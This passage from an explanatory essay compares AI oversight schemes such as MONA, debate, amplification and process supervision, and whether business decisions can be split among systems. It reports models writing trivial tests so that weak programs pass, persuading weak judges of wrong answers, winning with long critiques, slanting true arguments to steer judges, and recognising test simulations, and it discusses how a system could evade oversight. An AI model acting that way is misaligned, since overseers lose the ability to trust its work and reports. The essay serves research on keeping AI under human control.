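In MONA it learns to pick the action with the highest

reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer's approval is an estimate of how useful an action will be later, made without seeing its results. The system can still follow long plans, but training doesn't reward it for learning plans whose steps make no sense to the overseer.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge:

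1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
5. One system's gain is the other's loss, so training pushes each of them to win.

In one example, Alice and Bob debate before a judge where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no argument left that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears about other considerations, such as Bali's beaches, only if the dispute depends on them.

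This keeps the judge's work short. With ten possible statements at each of six turns, there are a million possible debates, and the judge reads one. Irving and colleagues argued that when both sides play well, one path is evidence about all the others, much as a single game between two strong Go players is evidence about who is better. With perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which includes problems that need little memory but an astronomical amount of time. The argument depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and they said only experiments could show whether this holds in a given setting.

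Debate doesn't restrict how a debater works. A debater can be a single system that has read everything the company holds, and after training it can answer questions without debating. The essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* defends debate without assuming that hard thinking can be broken into pieces.

### Who splits the question and combines the answers

The residue ends up in a different place in each scheme.

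| Scheme | What has to be divisible | Who is left with the residue |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Producing the answer, at least well enough to train a model | Whoever chooses the subquestions and combines the answers |
| AI services | Producing the work | Whoever assigns the services their tasks and fits the results together |
| Process supervision | Producing the work, in steps that people can judge | Whoever chooses the steps and foresees where they lead |
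| Debate | Checking the answer | The debaters, who can see everything, and whoever chooses the question |

Ought thinks the system could learn to choose the steps itself, much as Christiano and colleagues expect a model to learn to choose subquestions. Learning this is harder for a one-off decision, such as the software company's purchase of its rival. To divide that decision well, a helper would have to know that the bonuses depend on whether the office stays open. But a helper who knows such things about the whole deal no longer has a context-limited subtask.

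Richard Ngo argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that a service that combines other services to do new tasks would need a broad understanding of the world, and probably a long time horizon so that it could carry out and monitor complex plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo expected Drexler to reply that the combining service could consist of bounded services. The question would then be how well such an arrangement could compete with a unified service.

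Debate avoids much of this difficulty because nobody has to divide up the thinking. But the debaters argue only about the question they are given, so someone else still has to notice if it is the wrong question.

### Harmless steps in a harmful plan

Suppose an AI system that runs a medical supplier proposes merging the complaints line with the sales office to save money, replacing the outside inspector with a cheaper one whose visits the system schedules, and paying plant managers according to the defect rates they report. A reviewer who sees only one of these proposals could reasonably approve it. Together, they leave hardly anyone able to discover faulty products. The system might have proposed them to hide faults, or merely because it is good at cutting costs.

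Farquhar and colleagues produced a small version of this. They trained a language model to write tests for a program and then write the program. The training rewarded correct tests but didn't measure how well they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so almost any program could pass them. Its programs passed these tests but did badly on a separate set of good ones. The model trained with MONA earned less training reward but wrote much better programs.

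MONA worked here because it removed the reward for setting up an easy second step. It doesn't stop a system already pursuing a harmful plan from proposing one acceptable step at a time, and Farquhar and colleagues say it guarantees nothing about such a system.

Debates can go wrong in the same way. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes debaters who gave a false impression using only correct claims. Their opponents had to choose one claim to attack, and none was wrong. Barnes and Christiano fixed this by letting the opponent dispute whether the claims together supported the answer, which in effect added a check of the whole argument.

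A correct verdict may not be enough to make a debate safe either. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can often win with any of several accurate arguments and can choose the ones that also serve another purpose. In their mathematical model, a debater slants each report too slightly to lose, but the information this gives the judge about an unrelated matter can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. For example, an AI adviser might win fifty debates about individual projects while choosing true examples that convince the directors the research department is failing.

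A person or system has to check the plan as a whole, and doing so requires much of the context that splitting was meant to withhold. Designers can leave the work that resists splitting to humans, give it to one fully informed system, split only the checking, or accept worse decisions.

### Keep the residue human

People could make the decisions that resist splitting and leave the rest to AI. This would work best if Van den Steen is right that a few core choices can guide hundreds of others. Directors could choose the market and the main product, and AI systems could work out the decisions that follow. People would keep the power to refuse any of those decisions.

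The main cost is speed. Let *h* be the share of the original working time that stays human, and suppose AI does the rest *s* times faster. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Gene Amdahl made the same argument about computers in 1967. If a project used to take 100 days and people still do 10 days of the work, AI that is 100 times faster finishes the other 90 days' work in 0.9 days, so the whole project takes 10.9 days.

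| Share that stays human | Gain if AI is 100 times faster | Gain if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 9 times | 10 times |
| 1% | about 50 times | 100 times |
| None | 100 times | no limit |

Mintzberg's executives spent six or seven hours a week on strategy and negotiation. An executive who kept only that work and handed the rest of a 40-hour week to AI that was 100 times faster would get through the same work about six times as fast.

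A competitor that removed people altogether would be eleven times as fast as a company with a 10% human share, but only twice as fast as one with a 1% share. The temptation to remove people is therefore weaker when they do only a small share of the work. These figures assume that human and AI work can't overlap and that the AI would do the human part equally well.

Ngo expected that once a chief executive could not improve on one AI system's strategic advice or another's execution of it, companies would have no reason to keep the chief executive. They would then merge their narrow systems into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

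Owners and courts have a reason to keep a human in charge, since they want somebody to answer for the result. But that human may be in charge only in title. A chief executive who can't improve on the advice is like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss, who does best by approving whatever is proposed. To do more than approve proposals, the chief executive has to spend time studying them, and this time is part of the human share of the work that slows the company down.

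### Give it to one fully informed system

A single system that read all five reports on the acquisition would have a good chance of noticing that they conflict, and it wouldn't lose information in handoffs or have to wait for people. If Barnard and Brooks are right about integrative judgment, and the system is good at using what it knows, this arrangement should also make the best decisions.

Giving a system more context removes the protection that limited context offered. Ought argues that hidden bad goals are most likely to cause trouble when a model can hide extensive knowledge from its overseers, and that limiting its memory and computation reduces the risk. A system that knows who reviews its plans, what they check and when they are busy has far more information it could use to evade oversight than one that knows only how many hotels a van can reach.

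People would need other grounds for trusting such a system. They could study its internal workings, monitor what it does, or test it in simulated companies, though it might recognise the simulation, as Claude Fable 5.2 did. Ought sees research on models' internal workings as a complement to splitting work, and expects people to depend on that research less as they get better at splitting. A company that gives up splitting therefore has to depend on the research more.

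The sacrifice may be smaller than it looks, because a scheme that splits work among many services could still have a fully informed coordinator. But limiting the other services' context does little to stop a coordinator that has bad goals and can choose their tasks. People also have to spend time defining and supervising all those tasks. One reader suggested to Ought that people might better spend their limited time specifying the results they want.

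### Split only the checking

Debate lets one system work with the full context while people check its conclusions in small pieces. If this works, a company gets integrated decisions and its directors need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which one debater writes out every step of a calculation, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation with a million steps, the judge reads about 23 bits, each a single yes or no. This result assumes the debaters can find any error that exists.

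When Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could find the mistake. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can prove that the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks some value *X* and makes two claims, that the number has no prime factor below *X* and that it has none above *X*. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't tell which without factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. If the debate moves to either claim, the dishonest debater splits that claim again.

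One debater says a long argument is sound, and the other says it contains a mistake somewhere. The judge sees the same thing whether the argument is flawed or the critic is dishonest. Checking a few steps doesn't help much, because if one of a thousand steps is false, the judge has to check 500 of them for an even chance of finding it.

A finance chief with thirty years' experience could easily be sure that a merger plan is wrong but unable to say which of its 400 assumptions is false. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justifiably confident far more often than they can write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. They concluded that many important decisions have no supporting argument small enough or sturdy enough to verify through debate, and that amplification has the same limit.

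*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate that an honest side with limited computing power can always win. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form a human could judge, so the method covers fewer problems.

In Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the two sides have different jobs:

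1. The prover gives an answer and breaks it into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover chooses a subclaim to examine and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge.
5. The prover earns more for exposing a larger error in the estimates, and only if it named the direction correctly.

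The estimator no longer has to find the mistake. Suppose a false argument has ten subclaims, one of them is wrong, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably choose a true one, for which the estimate was off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the mistake in the same way at the next level, the estimate there is off by one point. The prover gains almost nothing by hiding mistakes it can't locate itself.

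This protection has two drawbacks. The estimator's work grows roughly eightfold with each additional subclaim in a split, so each split has to be small. The estimator can also defeat some correct arguments by assigning slightly too low a probability to many of their subclaims. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities. If every subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion may have at most a chance ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. Three of the researchers found a mistake in how the first version defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

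*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the rules. The challenger either shows that the argument is too sensitive, which wins the debate, or picks a subclaim at random for further examination. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If the first debater says two-thirds of them do when fewer than half do, at least a quarter of the papers it counted as supporting the claim don't. A random check therefore has at least a one in four chance of catching the lie, and ρ is 4. But if the debater says exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single false count changes the verdict, and a random check may have only a one in 50 chance of finding it.

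These chances multiply as the debate goes deeper. With three levels, the sturdy argument requires on the order of 4³, or 64, debates. Searching every branch would mean checking 99³, or nearly a million, claims. Li and colleagues also proved that no other method can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a source of answers with no known structure.

This is a problem for plans whose parts all have to fit together. If a strategy fails when any one of 20 subclaims is false, ρ is 20, and three levels of such claims would take on the order of 8,000 debates. The interactions that make a decision hard to split can therefore also make it hard to check. A company might avoid this with a sturdier argument, for example that a merger still pays if any five of its 20 assumptions fail, but the company would then have to give up plans that are right but leave no margin for error.

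### What debate has achieved in experiments

When an executive asks one AI system for advice and decides whether to accept it, researchers call the arrangement consultancy (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026). In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared consultancy with debate in experiments with 507 people. They used questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, each with one right and one wrong answer. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser, who might be arguing for either answer, made no significant difference.

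Weaker AI judges gained less consistently. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. If a company lets a cheaper model judge the debates to save its directors' time, it may lose much of the benefit.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a weak AI judge benefits from debate. On programming and logic problems, adding a critic helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, which tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, so a company might not need long debates.

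Debate has also worked as a training method. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge of wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then fell. When the model also trained as a critic of its own solutions, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed high much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers.

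In early trials, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues solved this by penalising critiques over a limit of up to 150 words, but they concede that the limit can keep a critic from explaining its objection properly. An objection to a merger would be hard to fit within 150 words.

Mistakes by the judge may also do more damage than they seem to. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn from verdicts what the judge would accept. When a learner is trained on labelled examples, its rate of mistakes can settle near the rate of wrong labels, but the paper proves that in some debate problems each wrong verdict can cause many mistakes, whatever the learning method. Lechner and colleagues also suspect that AI systems will surpass people mainly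 by having learned more about the world, and less by calculating faster. If so, AI debaters would resemble the finance chief, who knows something that is hard to prove.

The experiments with human and AI judges all used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell who was right, but boards seldom have known answers to check against.

### Accept worse decisions

A company could also split the work anyway and accept the loss. The loss may be too small to notice in decisions the company makes often, and it could still be worth accepting in unusual ones if the alternative is a powerful system that nobody can check.

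Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA keeps a system from learning any strategy its overseers can't follow, including excellent ones as well as harmful ones. They give the example of a move that AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer asked to approve the move in advance would probably have refused. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited, but propose it for much more capable ones.

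A company that accepts worse decisions for the sake of safety pays for them itself, while most of the benefit, a lower risk that an AI system does serious damage, goes to people outside the company. Suppose a supermarket chain keeps 3% of its sales as profit, and splitting its decisions costs it 1% of sales. Its profit falls by a third, while a rival that lets one informed system decide loses nothing. Few companies would accept that loss for long unless their customers, insurers or lenders rewarded them for it.

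A law that required every chain to split its decisions would remove the rival's advantage. The chains could then recover some of the cost by raising prices, and their owners would bear the rest. Raising prices is harder for companies with competitors abroad, where the law may not apply. A hospital or government department may have no competitors, but worse decisions would still harm patients and citizens.

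Ought expected strong pressure in the same direction inside AI systems. Developers can nearly always improve a system's score on a measure by training all its parts together for that score, but the parts soon stop making sense on their own. Ought hoped that trouble with early advanced systems would persuade people to supervise the process in the most important uses, and thought laws might help. People could make that switch only if someone had already learned to build systems supervised this way that could compete.
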